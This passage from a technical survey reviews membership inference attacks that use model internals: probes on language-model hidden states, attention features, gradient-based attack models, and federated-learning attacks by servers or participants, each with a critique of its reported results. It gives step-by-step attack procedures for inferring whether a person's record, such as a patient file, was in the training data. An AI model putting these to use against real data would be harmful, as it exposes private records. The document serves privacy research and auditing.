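1. Run each text through the model and average every layer's hidden states over the tokens.
2. Train a separate probe on each layer's average, using texts with known membership.
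3. Report the AUC of the layer whose probe does best.

They usually took 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each source of text and trained the classifier on 80% of them. An attacker would therefore need about 800 known members per source for training, not just for choosing a threshold.

The results depend heavily on which non-members the test uses. MIMIR has several versions, which allow different amounts of overlap between members and non-members. In the hardest, up to 80% of a non-member's 13-word sequences may also occur in members. In the easiest one used here, the limit is 20% of a non-member's 7-word sequences. The table gives the AUC on a Pythia model with 12 billion weights.

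| Source of text | Loss, hardest version | Probes, hardest version | Loss, easiest version | Probes, easiest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.570 | 0.666 | 0.690 |
| Medical papers | 0.506 | 0.580 | 0.780 | 0.980 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.600 | 0.574 | 0.660 |
| Maths problems | 0.485 | 0.600 | 0.921 | 0.950 |
| Computer code | 0.678 | 0.770 | 0.878 | 0.930 |

On medical papers, the same method applied to the same model scores 0.58 or 0.98 depending on the choice of texts. Much of the high score must come from differences between the two groups of texts that are unrelated to training. The evidence is even clearer on WikiMIA, where the probes reached 0.99 but earlier researchers had already reached 0.987 with simple rules that ignore the model.

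The hardest version gives better evidence, and there the probes beat the loss attack on every source. Part of that gain may come from the labelled examples, because the probes trained on 1,600 texts of known status and the loss attack on none. Comparing the probes with a classifier trained on the model's output probabilities and the same labels would show how much the activations add. Picking the best layer also raises the score a little. With 200 members and 200 non-members in the test set, a probe that had learned nothing would score 0.5, give or take about 0.03. This model has 36 layers, and the highest of 36 independent scores like that would be about 0.56, or 0.54 if each were an average over three runs. Scores from neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is probably smaller.

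Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues also tested LLaVA-OneVision, a model that takes images and text together. They took members from the official training splits of its datasets and non-members from the test splits. The AUC exceeded 0.6 in 86% of these experiments, compared with 65% for text-only models. The AUC was only 0.57 on the one dataset without images, so much of the signal may come from the images.

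A probe on raw activations has to discover for itself which patterns matter. *memTrace*, from Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Breadcrumbs*, instead starts from guesses about how a model processes memorised text and computes features to match:

- The hidden state should change less from one layer to the next, because the model can take a shortcut to a familiar continuation. The features are the distance and the angle between a token's hidden states in consecutive layers.
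- Attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the others, should concentrate on fewer tokens.
- Fewer units should be active, and those more strongly.
- The average hidden state should change more smoothly as the model reads further.
- Predictions should be more confident, and more evenly so across the text.

For Pythia-1B this gives 2,085 features. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, trains on 80% of the labelled records, so this attack also needs known members. The average AUC was 0.85 on benchmarks that included the hardest version of MIMIR as well as WikiMIA and BookMIA, a set of book excerpts. This average is hard to interpret because the benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. Nearly a third of the features (650) also measure prediction confidence, so the score doesn't isolate what hidden states and attention contribute. The guesses are a better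 fit for text that the model saw many times than for text it saw once, which is the usual case in pre-training.

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Was My Data Used for Training?*, avoided mismatched groups by creating the members themselves. They collected texts that first appeared after the target models' original training had ended, fine-tuned the models on some of them, and kept the rest as non-members. Their attack, NART, records the last token's activations in every layer and summarises them, for example as histograms. A neural network then learns a measure of distance that places members close together and non-members further away. The AUC was about 0.98 on five models. The two groups come from the same source, but fine-tuning on a few thousand texts leaves a much stronger trace than pre-training on trillions of tokens. For comparison, Hayes et al. (2025), in *Exploring the Limits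 of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, found that strong attacks on pre-trained language models stay below an AUC of 0.7 in practical settings.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor needs known members and non-members. They suggest sorting public texts by date, treating those from before the model's training as members and later ones as non-members. But they reject this split for their own tests because a classifier can learn to recognise the period instead of membership. An auditor who followed the suggestion would train the attack on data with this flaw. Some of the older texts labelled as members may also not have been in the training set.

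### Attention patterns

Attention weights control how much each token draws on the other tokens. Each layer has several "heads", and for a text of T tokens each head produces a T × T matrix whose rows add up to 1. Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *AttenMIA*, expected these matrices to be more sharply focused on members and to change in a more regular way from layer to layer. Their attack works like this:

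1. Compare each head's matrix with that of the same-numbered head in the next layer, using their correlation, the size of their difference, and the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.
2. For each token, compute the average position it attends to. If a token gives weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to positions 1, 2 and 3, its centre of attention is 2.3. If the weights in the next layer are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the centre moves by 0.4, to 2.7. Record the mean and variance of these movements.
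3. Change the text by dropping tokens, replacing tokens, or putting an unrelated text in front, and measure how far each head's attention shifts.
4. Train a small neural network on these features to classify texts as members or non-members.

Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so head 5 in one layer has no special relationship to head 5 in the next. But the numbering is the same for every text, so a classifier trained on the target model can still use the comparison, though one trained on a separate shadow model probably couldn't.

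The paper's threat model assumes the attacker has the weights but no training data. But its algorithm takes labelled members and non-members as input, and the experiments train the classifier on four fifths of each benchmark and test it on the rest. Repeating the attack therefore requires known members.

On WikiMIA texts of 32 tokens, the AUC was at least 0.976 on all five models tested, and the TPR at 1% FPR ranged from 66% to 95%. On texts of 128 tokens, the TPR at the same FPR averaged 45% to 49%. Zaree and colleagues suggest that longer texts add noise. WikiMIA also has fewer long texts, so the classifier has fewer examples to learn from.

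With the features from step 3, the attack on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights reached an AUC on MIMIR of 1.0 for computer code and maths problems and 0.73 for Wikipedia. But a simple score based on output probabilities reached 0.88 on the code and 0.86 on the maths. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues tested the loss on a larger Pythia model, where it scored about that well only on easier versions of MIMIR. On the hardest version, it scored 0.68 on the code and 0.49 on the maths. Zaree and colleagues therefore probably used an easier version, so their perfect scores are little evidence of how well the attack works on closely matched texts.

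Two other findings fit poorly with the idea that the attack detects memorisation. Removing duplicates from the training data normally reduces memorisation, but on Pythia models trained on deduplicated data the AUC changed by at most 0.02. Zaree and colleagues conclude that deduplication is a weak defence, but the AUC would also stay about the same if the classifier were mostly recognising differences between the two groups of texts. The paper also contradicts itself about step 3. It first predicts that changing the text shifts attention more for members, and shows this in a plot, but later describes members as the more stable group. The classifier works either way because it learns the direction from the labels.

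On medical papers, each of the 24 layers of a smaller Pythia model gave some signal about membership, and late layers had no clear advantage. Combining all the layers worked best.

### How activations move after a gradient step

*G-Drift*, the attack in which Ranjan and colleagues take one step of gradient ascent on each record, also depends mainly on activations. Removing the two measurements of the last hidden state's component along a random direction lowered the AUC on Llama from 0.960 to 0.904, a larger drop than from removing everything measured after the step. The attacker needs known members to train the classifier, but probably fewer than the 350 used in each experiment, because the classifier combines only seven numbers.

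Ranjan and colleagues argue that training anchors a member's representation, so that the step moves it in a smaller and more orderly way. Their measurements conflict. The component along the random direction changed less for members on average, but the hidden state as a whole moved slightly further (0.72 against 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1). In a separate example, they asked in three different ways where the Eiffel Tower is. The component changed by 0.99 in a model trained on the fact and by 0.05 to 0.09 in a model that wasn't, the opposite of the average result.

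A random direction has no inherent meaning, so the classifier will use any consistent difference between members and non-members along it. The reading before the step comes from the end of the question, before the answer, so it depends only on the question. Some non-members were questions about recent events, which may give different readings whether or not the model trained on them.

### An input optimised against activations

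*LeakBoost* uses activations to build a new image, and then attacks the new image instead of the original record:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the noise and the record through the model and compute the mean squared difference between their activations in a chosen group of layers.
3. Compute the gradient of this difference with respect to the noise image's pixels, and change the pixels to reduce it.
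4. Repeat 80 to 200 times.
5. Apply GLiR to the resulting image, with thresholds set for the desired FPR.

The idea is that the optimised image exaggerates differences between how the model represents members and non-members. The paper's summary reports that the AUC rises from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88, but this describes three of the eight combinations of model and dataset:

| Model | Data | AUC, GLiR alone | AUC, optimised image | TPR at 1% FPR, GLiR alone | TPR at 1% FPR, optimised image |
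|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-4 | CIFAR-10 | 0.534 | 0.811 | 0.9% | 11.8% |
| ViT-4 | CIFAR-100 | 0.624 | 0.838 | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.578 | 0.885 | 1.3% | 20.2% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.675 | 0.653 | 1.6% | 30.5% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.557 | 0.546 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.637 | 0.591 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.584 | 0.530 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
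| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.718 | 0.678 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The AUC fell in the other five. AlexNet on CIFAR-100 was unusual because its AUC fell but the attack found almost twenty times as many members at 1% FPR, which is a large improvement for an attacker who wants to identify a few members with confidence. The gains were substantial on AlexNet and on ViT-4, a small vision transformer, but there was little or no gain on DenseNet or ResNet-18. The optimised images also gave no systematic improvement when other detectors, including IA, replaced GLiR.

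This attack trains no classifier, and an attacker can set a threshold for a given FPR using only non-members. But the experimenters chose the attack's settings using known members, which the attacker does not have under the threat model. They tried 72 combinations of step count, learning rate, layer group and whether pixel values were limited. They chose the best one for each model using 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members, and then tested it on separate records. GLiR, as defined in the paper, also needs the average gradient of members, though an attacker could perhaps assume that this is close to zero in a fully trained model.

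The attack's success depends heavily on its settings. On ViT-4, the signal was strongest after 80 steps and had almost disappeared after 200. On AlexNet with CIFAR-100, some combinations of settings worked well and others badly, with no clear pattern. An attacker who doesn't know any members would have to guess the settings, or tune them on a shadow model and hope they also work on the target model.

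The explanation also does not easily account for the decline with more steps, because a longer optimisation should bring the image's activations closer to the record's. The paper suggests that the extra steps smooth away the subtle differences between members and non-members. On ViT-4, matching the middle or late layers worked much better than matching the early ones, and matching all layers at once was no better than matching the best group.

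## Training an attack model on known members

An attacker who knows some of the training records can train a classifier on records whose membership status is known, then use it to score the rest. Nasr and colleagues developed this method for white-box access in a paper whose final version appeared in 2019. Most of the attacks described earlier on language models' gradients and hidden states use the same method. The 2019 accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the target models were small and three of the five fitted their training data almost perfectly.

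The simplest way to extend earlier work to the white-box setting was to train shadow models and give their activations to the attack model. *Stolen Memories* (2019), which proposes a white-box attack that needs no training records, notes that this did not work well. Nasr and colleagues therefore trained their attack model on the target model itself, so the attacker had to know a large part of the training data already. Most earlier research had not assumed this.

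### The procedure

The attack has five steps:

1. Run each labelled record through the target model and keep the output, the activations of every hidden layer and the loss. Then backpropagate and keep the gradient for each layer's weights.
2. Feed each of these signals, and the record's true label, to its own small network. For most signals this network has two layers, with 128 and 64 units. For gradients, a convolutional layer with 1,000 filters comes first. In a fully connected layer, each filter covers all the gradient entries that belong to one unit, so the attack model can learn a pattern once and look for it in every unit.
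3. Join the results and pass them through four more layers, which reduce them to a single number h.
4. Adjust all these networks together so that h is close to 1 for members and close to 0 for non-members. The quantity to minimise is the sum of (h − 1)² over the known members plus the sum of h² over the known non-members.
5. Compute the same signals for a new record and use h as its membership score.

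An attack model that uses a separate network for each signal is smaller than a single fully connected network that takes all the signals together, so it needs fewer labelled records for training.

Each training batch contains 32 members and 32 non-members. This balance matters when the attacker knows far more of one group than the other. Otherwise, an attack model trained on 25,000 members and 5,000 non-members could be right 83% of the time during training by always predicting "member", without learning to tell the two groups apart.

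The number of labelled records was large in all three tasks:

| Data | Target's training records | Known members | Known non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 50,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| Texas100 (hospital stays) | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Purchase100 (shopping histories) | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In every case the attacker knew half of the training set and tried to identify the other half. (The paper lists 10,000 further members for testing the attack on Texas100, but only 5,000 would have remained.)

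### What the gradients added

For CIFAR-100, Nasr and colleagues attacked three networks that other people had trained and published. They trained the Texas100 and Purchase100 models themselves. The test sets contained equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Target model | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data | Attack on final output | Attack on all layers' outputs | Attack on gradients |
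|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 99% | 44% | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 89% | 73% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 100% | 82% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Texas100 | 81.6% | 52% | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Purchase100 | 100% | 80% | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

Adding activations to the final output improved the attack by at most 0.4 points. Adding gradients improved it by between 5 and 7 points on three of the models, but by only 0.9 on AlexNet. AlexNet was so overfitted, with a gap of 55 points between training and test accuracy, that the attack could infer most of what it found from the outputs alone.

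The paper's introduction gives the black-box accuracy on DenseNet as 54.5%, but its table gives 67.7%. The lower figure would triple the apparent benefit of the gradients. The table is probably right, because the attack on all the layers' outputs also scored 67.7%. The benefit also depends on the metric. Carlini and colleagues later found that gradient norms raised the AUC of their attacks but did not help at low false-positive rates. Nasr and colleagues also kept whichever version of the attack model did best on the test records, so all their figures are slightly too high.

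The gradient attack was 10 points more accurate on DenseNet than on ResNet, although the two networks had similar gaps between training and test accuracy (18 and 16 points). Nasr and colleagues conclude that the gap is a poor measure of white-box leakage, and suggest that larger networks memorise more, since DenseNet had 25.6 million weights and ResNet 1.7 million. But ResNet also misclassified 11% of its training images, and those images would still have had large gradients, so comparing the two networks can't separate the effect of size from the effect of a closer fit to the training data.

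They also compared AlexNet's layers. The last layer's gradient alone gave 75.1% accuracy, and accuracy fell steadily with each earlier layer, to 72.6% for the fourth from the end. Combining all the gradients with all the layers' outputs gave 75.18%. For a model like this one, an auditor could therefore compute only the last layer's gradient and lose almost no accuracy. The experiment is weaker evidence about DenseNet, where gradients mattered more and other layers may have held the useful information.

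The size of the gradient seems to provide much of the information that distinguishes members from non-members. On Purchase100, the last layer's gradient norm fell during training for members but not for non-members. On CIFAR-100, the attack did best on the classes where the gradient norms of members and non-members differed most. An auditor can check this difference class by class before training an attack model, although the check also requires some known members.

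### How many known members the attack needs

Nasr and colleagues repeated the AlexNet attack with fewer labelled images and the same test images:

| Known non-members | Known members | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 73.2% |
| 2,000 | 15,000 | 73.7% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 74.8% |
| 5,000 | 25,000 | 75.1% |

With 10,000 known members, a fifth of the training set, the white-box attack was less accurate than the black-box attack on the same model, which reached 74.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair if the black-box attack had all 25,000 known members, since it would probably also lose accuracy with fewer. Still, an attacker with 10,000 known members may gain nothing from the gradients of a model like AlexNet.

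The number of non-members limited accuracy more than the number of members did. Adding 3,000 non-members raised accuracy by 1.1 points, while adding 10,000 members raised it by 0.3. An attacker short of labelled data should therefore collect more non-members first, since they are usually much easier to find.

How closely the target model fits its data can matter more than the number of known members. Wunderlich, Bernau and colleagues (2021), in *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-Off in Differentially Private Hierarchical Text Classification*, used nearly the same attack model on classifiers that sort texts into categories and subcategories. They also assumed that the attacker knows half of the records. One target was BERT, a pre-trained language model, which they fine-tuned to sort a retailer's product descriptions:

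| Training records | Passes over the data | Gap between training and test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41,625 | 14 | 7.6 points | 53.1% |
| 41,625 | 100 | 8.5 points | 54.0% |
| 4,000 | 30 | 17.5 points | 64.6% |
| 400 | 30 | 25.5 points | 75.0% |

The gap is for the most detailed of the three category levels. The attack barely beat guessing with about 20,800 known members (half of 41,625), but it was right three times out of four with 200 (half of 400). The smallest model also chose the correct detailed category for only 38% of new products.

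Training for 100 passes instead of 14 doubled the average loss on test records, but Wunderlich and colleagues found that a few badly misclassified products caused the increase. The median loss fell by a similar amount for members and non-members, so a typical record became no easier to classify as one or the other. An auditor who relies on the average loss could therefore overestimate the risk.

Giving the attack model extra information about the hierarchy, such as whether the predicted category and subcategory were consistent, did not noticeably improve the attack on any dataset. Predicting more levels of categories slightly increased leakage. For a simpler model on the same products, attack accuracy rose from 51.4% with one level to 57.1% with seven.

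### Training without membership labels

Nasr and colleagues also designed a variant for an attacker who has some of the training records but doesn't know which ones they are. It replaces the labels with an assumption about the direction of the effect, namely that members have smaller gradients:

1. Compute the same signals as before for every record in an unlabelled pool that partly overlaps the training set.
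2. Train an encoder to compress each record's signals into one number, and a decoder to recover a few important quantities from that number. These are the loss, whether the prediction was correct, the probability of the true label, the uncertainty of the prediction and the gradient norm.
3. Discard the decoder and run the encoder on the records to be tested.
4. Use a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting numbers into two groups.
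5. Label the group with the smaller average gradient norm as members.

The encoder has to summarise all these quantities in a single number. They all tend to differ between members and non-members, so the number usually does too.

The labelled and unlabelled results are in separate tables of the paper. Side by side, they show how little the labels contributed:

| Target model | Gradients, with labels | Without labels | Shadow model |
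|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 75.0% | 70.5% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 71.2% | 64.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 64.3% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Texas100 | 68.3% | 66.3% | 65.3% |
| Purchase100 | 73.4% | 71.0% | 68.2% |

Knowing which records were members added between 0.1 and 3.1 points, but even without that knowledge the attacker still had the records. Nasr and colleagues say they used the same dataset sizes as before, so the CIFAR-100 pool would have contained 25,000 training images and only 5,000 others. An attacker with only population samples could not build such a pool.

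The method also has to test many records together, because the clustering needs two groups to separate. The test sets were half members and half non-members, which makes the groups easy to separate. Only a quarter of the 40,000 patients in the kidney clinic's register are members. If only one record in a hundred were a member, the algorithm might well separate easy cases from hard ones instead of members from non-members.

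The comparison with shadow models is weaker on CIFAR-100 than it looks. Nasr and colleagues trained the target and shadow models each on 50,000 of the dataset's 60,000 images, so the two training sets must have shared at least 40,000. A normal shadow attack assumes no known overlap. On Texas100 and Purchase100, the training sets were separate, and the unlabelled attack beat the shadow-model attack by 1.0 and 2.8 points respectively. The baseline also used only one shadow model per target.

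### Comparing two versions of a model

Sometimes an attacker has more than one version of the target model. A hospital might publish a model, collect more patient records, fine-tune the model on them and publish it again. Nasr and colleagues simulated this by training a model on 60% of the records and fine-tuning it on the other 40%. They gave the attacker both versions and used one attack model to process the signals from both.

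The attack distinguished the original training records from non-members with 68% to 75% accuracy, about the same as before, and the fine-tuning records from non-members with 67% to 72% accuracy. It also identified which of the two training sets a record came from with 58% to 64% accuracy. For the hospital, this could reveal roughly when a patient joined the clinic.

### Federated learning: what each party sees

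In federated learning, an attacker may see dozens or hundreds of versions of the model. In each round, a central server sends the current weights to the parties, often called clients. Each client trains on its own records and returns its new weights or gradients, and the server averages them.

Suppose the hospital trains its kidney model with three other clinics. The server sees each clinic's update separately and can attack the clinics one by one. A participating clinic sees only the average, so it can try to find out whether a patient's file is in another participant's data, but not which participant has it.

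Nasr and colleagues attacked this setting with the same attack model, giving each of its small networks the signals from several rounds at once. Limited computing power restricted them to five rounds per attack. On AlexNet, the choice of rounds made a large difference to the server's accuracy:

| Rounds observed | Server's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every 5th round from 5 to 25 | 57.4% |
| Every 10th round from 10 to 50 | 76.5% |
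| Every 50th round from 50 to 250 | 79.5% |
| Every 50th round from 100 to 300 | 85.1% |

A model may first learn general features and only later memorise unusual records. If so, stopping training early would protect the clients' data, and an attacker who left the group after 25 rounds would learn little.

The next table gives the results for four clients. A passive attacker only observes training, while an active one also interferes with it. Where the server is the attacker, the active column shows its most intrusive attack.

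| Model | Server, passive | Server, active | Participant, passive | Participant, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 85.1% | 92.1% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 79.2% | 87.3% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Texas100 | 66.4% | 71.7% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Purchase100 | 72.4% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 69.8% |

On CIFAR-100, the passive server, which sees the updates, did better than the attack on a single finished model, but on Texas100 and Purchase100 it did slightly worse. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, which dilutes each client's influence on the shared model.

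A participant's view becomes less informative as the group grows. On AlexNet, a passive participant's accuracy was 89.0% with two clients (counting the attacker), 78.1% with three, 76.7% with four and 67.2% with five. The figure for four clients contradicts the 73.1% in the table above for the same model and kind of attack. With 10,000 test images, random selection of the images would explain a difference of about one point, but not 3.6. Differences between training runs may explain the rest, in which case small differences elsewhere in these results mean little.

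The attacker still needed known members. For CIFAR-100, Nasr and colleagues gave the attack model 15,000 of the 30,000 images in a client's training set, along with 5,000 non-members. For Texas100 they gave it 4,000 of 8,000 records, and for Purchase100 5,000 of 10,000. A server that wanted to repeat the attack on the clinics would first have to obtain half of a clinic's patient files, which federated learning is largely meant to prevent. Some of the CIFAR-100 clients' training sets also overlapped, because four sets of 30,000 would need twice as many images as the dataset contains.

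### Active attacks

An active attacker raises the shared model's loss on the record in question and watches whether it falls again. If a client has the record in its training data, that client's training quickly lowers the loss; otherwise the loss tends to stay high. A malicious server can also withhold the other clients' contributions from one client, so that the client's model depends more heavily on its own data.

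Making the model worse on chosen records raised the attack's accuracy by about 3 points when the server was the attacker and by 3 to 5 points when a participant was. Nasr and colleagues tested this on only 100 members and 100 non-members, so each result could easily be off by 2 or 3 points. But all eight comparisons went in the same direction, which would be unlikely if making the model worse had no effect. The gains were larger when the attacker also isolated a client, which only the server can do.

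An active attacker risks discovery because manipulated updates may look different from honest ones. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) compares several attacks by malicious participants, including some that disguise the manipulated updates, and tests them against a server that filters suspicious updates.

### Using other clients as the reference

Several federated attacks from 2025 and 2026 need no known members and instead use what the server sees during training. *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that if no two clients share a record, at most one client's update can depend on it. The other clients' updates then serve as examples of updates computed without the record.

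To test whether a record belongs to a particular client, the server does the following:

1. In each round, compute the gradient of the loss on the record, using the current shared model.
2. Measure how closely each client's update points in the same direction as this gradient. The measure is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.
3. Discard unusually high values among the other clients, in case one of them has the record, and fit a normal distribution to the rest.
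4. Find the probability that a value from this distribution would be lower than the target client's value.
5. Average these probabilities over all the rounds, and guess "member" if the average is above a threshold.

Suppose the other clinics' similarities in one round have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and the target clinic's similarity is 0.04. That is two standard deviations above the mean, which gives a probability of 0.98. A non-member should average about 0.5 over many rounds. A second version of the attack uses the loss instead of the similarity.

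Step 3 discards values more than three standard deviations above the mean. It has no effect in the standard experiments, which had ten clients, because none of nine values can be more than √8 (about 2.8) standard deviations above their mean. Keeping all the values probably does little harm. If another client has the record, its high value raises the mean and correctly makes the target client look less like the owner.

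With ten clients and 300 rounds on CIFAR-100, the attack found 67% of members for an AlexNet model and 69% for a ResNet-18 model at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It was much weaker on diffusion models, where it found 3% to 4.5%.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tested the same attack in *United We Defend* and got far lower figures. Both groups used ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 and ten clients with similar data, but Bai and colleagues trained for 100 rounds. The table gives the TPR at 0.1% FPR. The first two attacks use only the target client's updates and track either the loss or the cosine similarity over time.

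| Attack | Zhu and colleagues, 300 rounds | Bai and colleagues, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Loss over time | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Average similarity | 44.0% | 6.4% |
| FedMIA with loss | 57.4% | 4.9% |
| FedMIA with similarity | 68.7% | 12.4% |

The number of rounds probably explains much of the difference. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the TPR also rose steeply over the first 200 rounds. After 100 rounds, the best version of FedMIA was barely ahead of an attack that only follows the loss. The AUC reflected little of this change, falling only from 0.89 to 0.82 with fewer rounds.

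Differences between the clients' data had an even larger effect. When Bai and colleagues divided the 100 classes very unevenly among the clients, the TPR of FedMIA with similarity rose from 12.6% to 76.0%. Zhu and colleagues reached 98% to 99% with a more uneven split. They note that in the extreme case, where a client has only one class, the label alone is a strong clue to whether a record belongs to that client. If a clinic treats only one rare kidney disease, anyone can guess that a patient with that disease was treated there, so a high score in this case is weak evidence that the model memorised the patient's file.

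The attack assumes that the clients' records do not overlap, which could be false if some patients attend two clinics. It also assumes that the server sees each client's update separately. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update, prevents this. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it blocks their attack but consider its overhead too high for many practical systems. Bai and colleagues add that participants can still attack the shared model, because they receive it in readable form.

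Bai and colleagues propose a defence for clients who trust each other. In each round, every client trains on only some of its classes and adds noise to its update. The noise cancels out when the server averages the updates. With two clients cooperating, the TPR of FedMIA with similarity fell from 12.4% to 3.1%, and the model's accuracy fell by one percentage point. With five, the TPR fell to 0.5% and accuracy fell by three points.

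### Finding a record in a single update

*Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ProjRes, an attack on clients who fine-tune a language model together. ProjRes uses the algebra of a single update instead of comparing clients. It relies on the formula for a linear layer's weight gradient. For one input h, this gradient is the column vector of the loss's derivatives with respect to the layer's outputs, multiplied by hᵀ. The gradient for a batch is the sum of these products, so each of its rows is a weighted sum of the batch's inputs.

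Suppose a layer has three inputs, and the two records in a batch give it the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Every row of the gradient then has the form (a, b, a + b). The first record's input fits this pattern exactly, but the input (1, 1, 0), from a record outside the batch, does not. The closest vector that fits is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), and the absolute differences between the two vectors add up to 2.

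ProjRes performs the same check in thousands of dimensions. The server runs a text through the model up to the layer that the clients are training, finds the combination of the gradient's rows closest to the resulting vector, and adds up the absolute differences between the two. It labels the text a member if the total is close to zero, typically below 0.01. A non-member could also produce a total this low by chance, but this is very unlikely if the batch supplies far fewer inputs than the layer has dimensions. The attack therefore works best with wide models and small batches.

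The server needs only one round of training, with no known members, population samples or shadow models. GLiR, the likelihood-ratio test on batch gradients, does need population samples.

Deng and colleagues tested four language models, with 30 clients and batches of 16 texts. The AUC was close to 1 in most cases. Older federated attacks did poorly on the two largest models, which have 8 and 14 billion weights: FedMIA's AUC was between 0.49 and 0.56. One reason may be that different texts produce very similar hidden states in these models, so their gradients are also similar and one client's update looks much like another's. (Deng and colleagues list FedMIA as an attack that requires shadow models, but Zhu and colleagues designed it specifically to avoid them.)

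These scores have a narrower meaning than the others in this section because "member" here means a text in the client's current batch of 16, not anywhere in its training set. To test the whole training set, a server would have to repeat the check in every round, and small error rates could add up. Each experiment also used only 100 non-members, too few to measure an FPR of 0.1%. However, the attack doesn't depend on memorisation, so it can detect a text the first time a client trains on it, even if the finished model retains no trace of it.

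*A Data-Free Membership Inference Attack on Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) also starts from one client's update. The attacker estimates the client's gradient from its weights before and after a round, then tries to construct artificial data that would produce the same gradient under a candidate label. If the reconstruction is good, the client probably has data of that kind. The attack requires no known members, but it is better at identifying a type of data than an individual record.

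An attacker who sees only the finished model's outputs cannot use these updates. *Res-MIA* (2026) describes a black-box attack for this case that works without training an attack model or shadow models. It outperformed earlier training-free attacks on a federated ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

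## Replacing known members with shadow and proxy models

An attacker who knows none of the target's members can use shadow models instead. An attack model trained on a shadow model's outputs usually works on the target too. The same approach often fails with hidden layers, because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order.

### Why hidden units do not line up

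Suppose a tiny version of the kidney model takes two test results, a and b, and has two hidden units. Network B is a copy of network A with the units swapped. The table shows the calculations for a patient with a = 3 and b = 1.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | max(0, a + b) = 4 | max(0, a − b) = 2 |
| Unit 2 | max(0, a − b) = 2 | max(0, a + b) = 4 |
| Score | 3 × unit 1 − unit 2 = 10 | 3 × unit 2 − unit 1 = 10 |

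Both networks give every patient the same score. But an attack model trained on network A might learn that members have an activation above 3 in unit 1, and then misclassify this patient on network B. Output units do not have this problem, because the labels fix their order.

If the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is 0.5, the gradient for the output weights is 0.5 times the activations, which gives (2, 1) in network A and (1, 2) in network B. Both vectors have an L2 norm of √5. This helps explain why the layer norms that Pang and colleagues used carried over from shadow models to the target.

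Two networks can compute the same function and still have different norms. For a ReLU unit, multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 makes the unit's activation ten times as large without changing the network's function. Networks trained with the same recipe probably differ much less in the scale of their units than in the order of their units.

*Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting* (Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues, 2023) measured how much reordering weakens an attack. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and attacked the activations of its last hidden layer. An attack model trained on known members of the target's training set reached an AUC of 0.805, while one trained on ten shadow models reached 0.509, close to random guessing.

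To find the cause, they changed one aspect of the shadow models' training at a time and measured how far the first layer's weights ended up from the target's:

| What differs from the target | Distance |
|---|---|
| Order of the training batches | 3.4 |
| Random choice of units to switch off during training (dropout) | 3.5 |
| Training data, with no records in common | 5.1 |
| All three of the above | 5.2 |
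| Random starting weights only | 12.1 |
| Everything | 12.4 |
| Nothing, but with the target's own units shuffled | 11.8 |

Different starting weights alone harm the attack as much as shuffling the units does. An attacker who knows the target's starting weights avoids much of this problem, and those weights are public if the developer fine-tuned a public model. With the target's starting weights, the shadow-model attack on the same activations reached an AUC of 0.750.

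### Features that do not refer to particular units

An attacker can also restrict the attack model's inputs to quantities that mean the same thing in every network. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Shailesh K, 2026) tries this on a language model that fills in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. The attack computes 46 numbers for each text, including the language model's uncertainty and the size of its hidden states. The most useful are the losses with 5%, 20%, 35% and 50% of the tokens masked.

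A classifier trained on known members reached an average AUC of 0.878 across six kinds of text, and one trained on three shadow models reached 0.858. The gap was larger at 1% FPR, where the TPR fell from 27.4% to 19.5%. The shadow-model attack still had an AUC of 0.843 when it used only the eight numbers for loss and uncertainty.

The paper's summary describes the shadow data as coming from unrelated domains, but according to the method section, the data came from all six domains together, including the target's. The result therefore shows that population samples can replace known members here, but it doesn't show that unrelated text can.

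Features computed from attention patterns gave an AUC of only 0.525 with shadow models, and Shailesh K concludes that they do not transfer. Reordering probably does not explain this result, because the target and shadow models all started from the same public model. The features also added almost nothing when the attacker knew members, so there may have been little signal to transfer.

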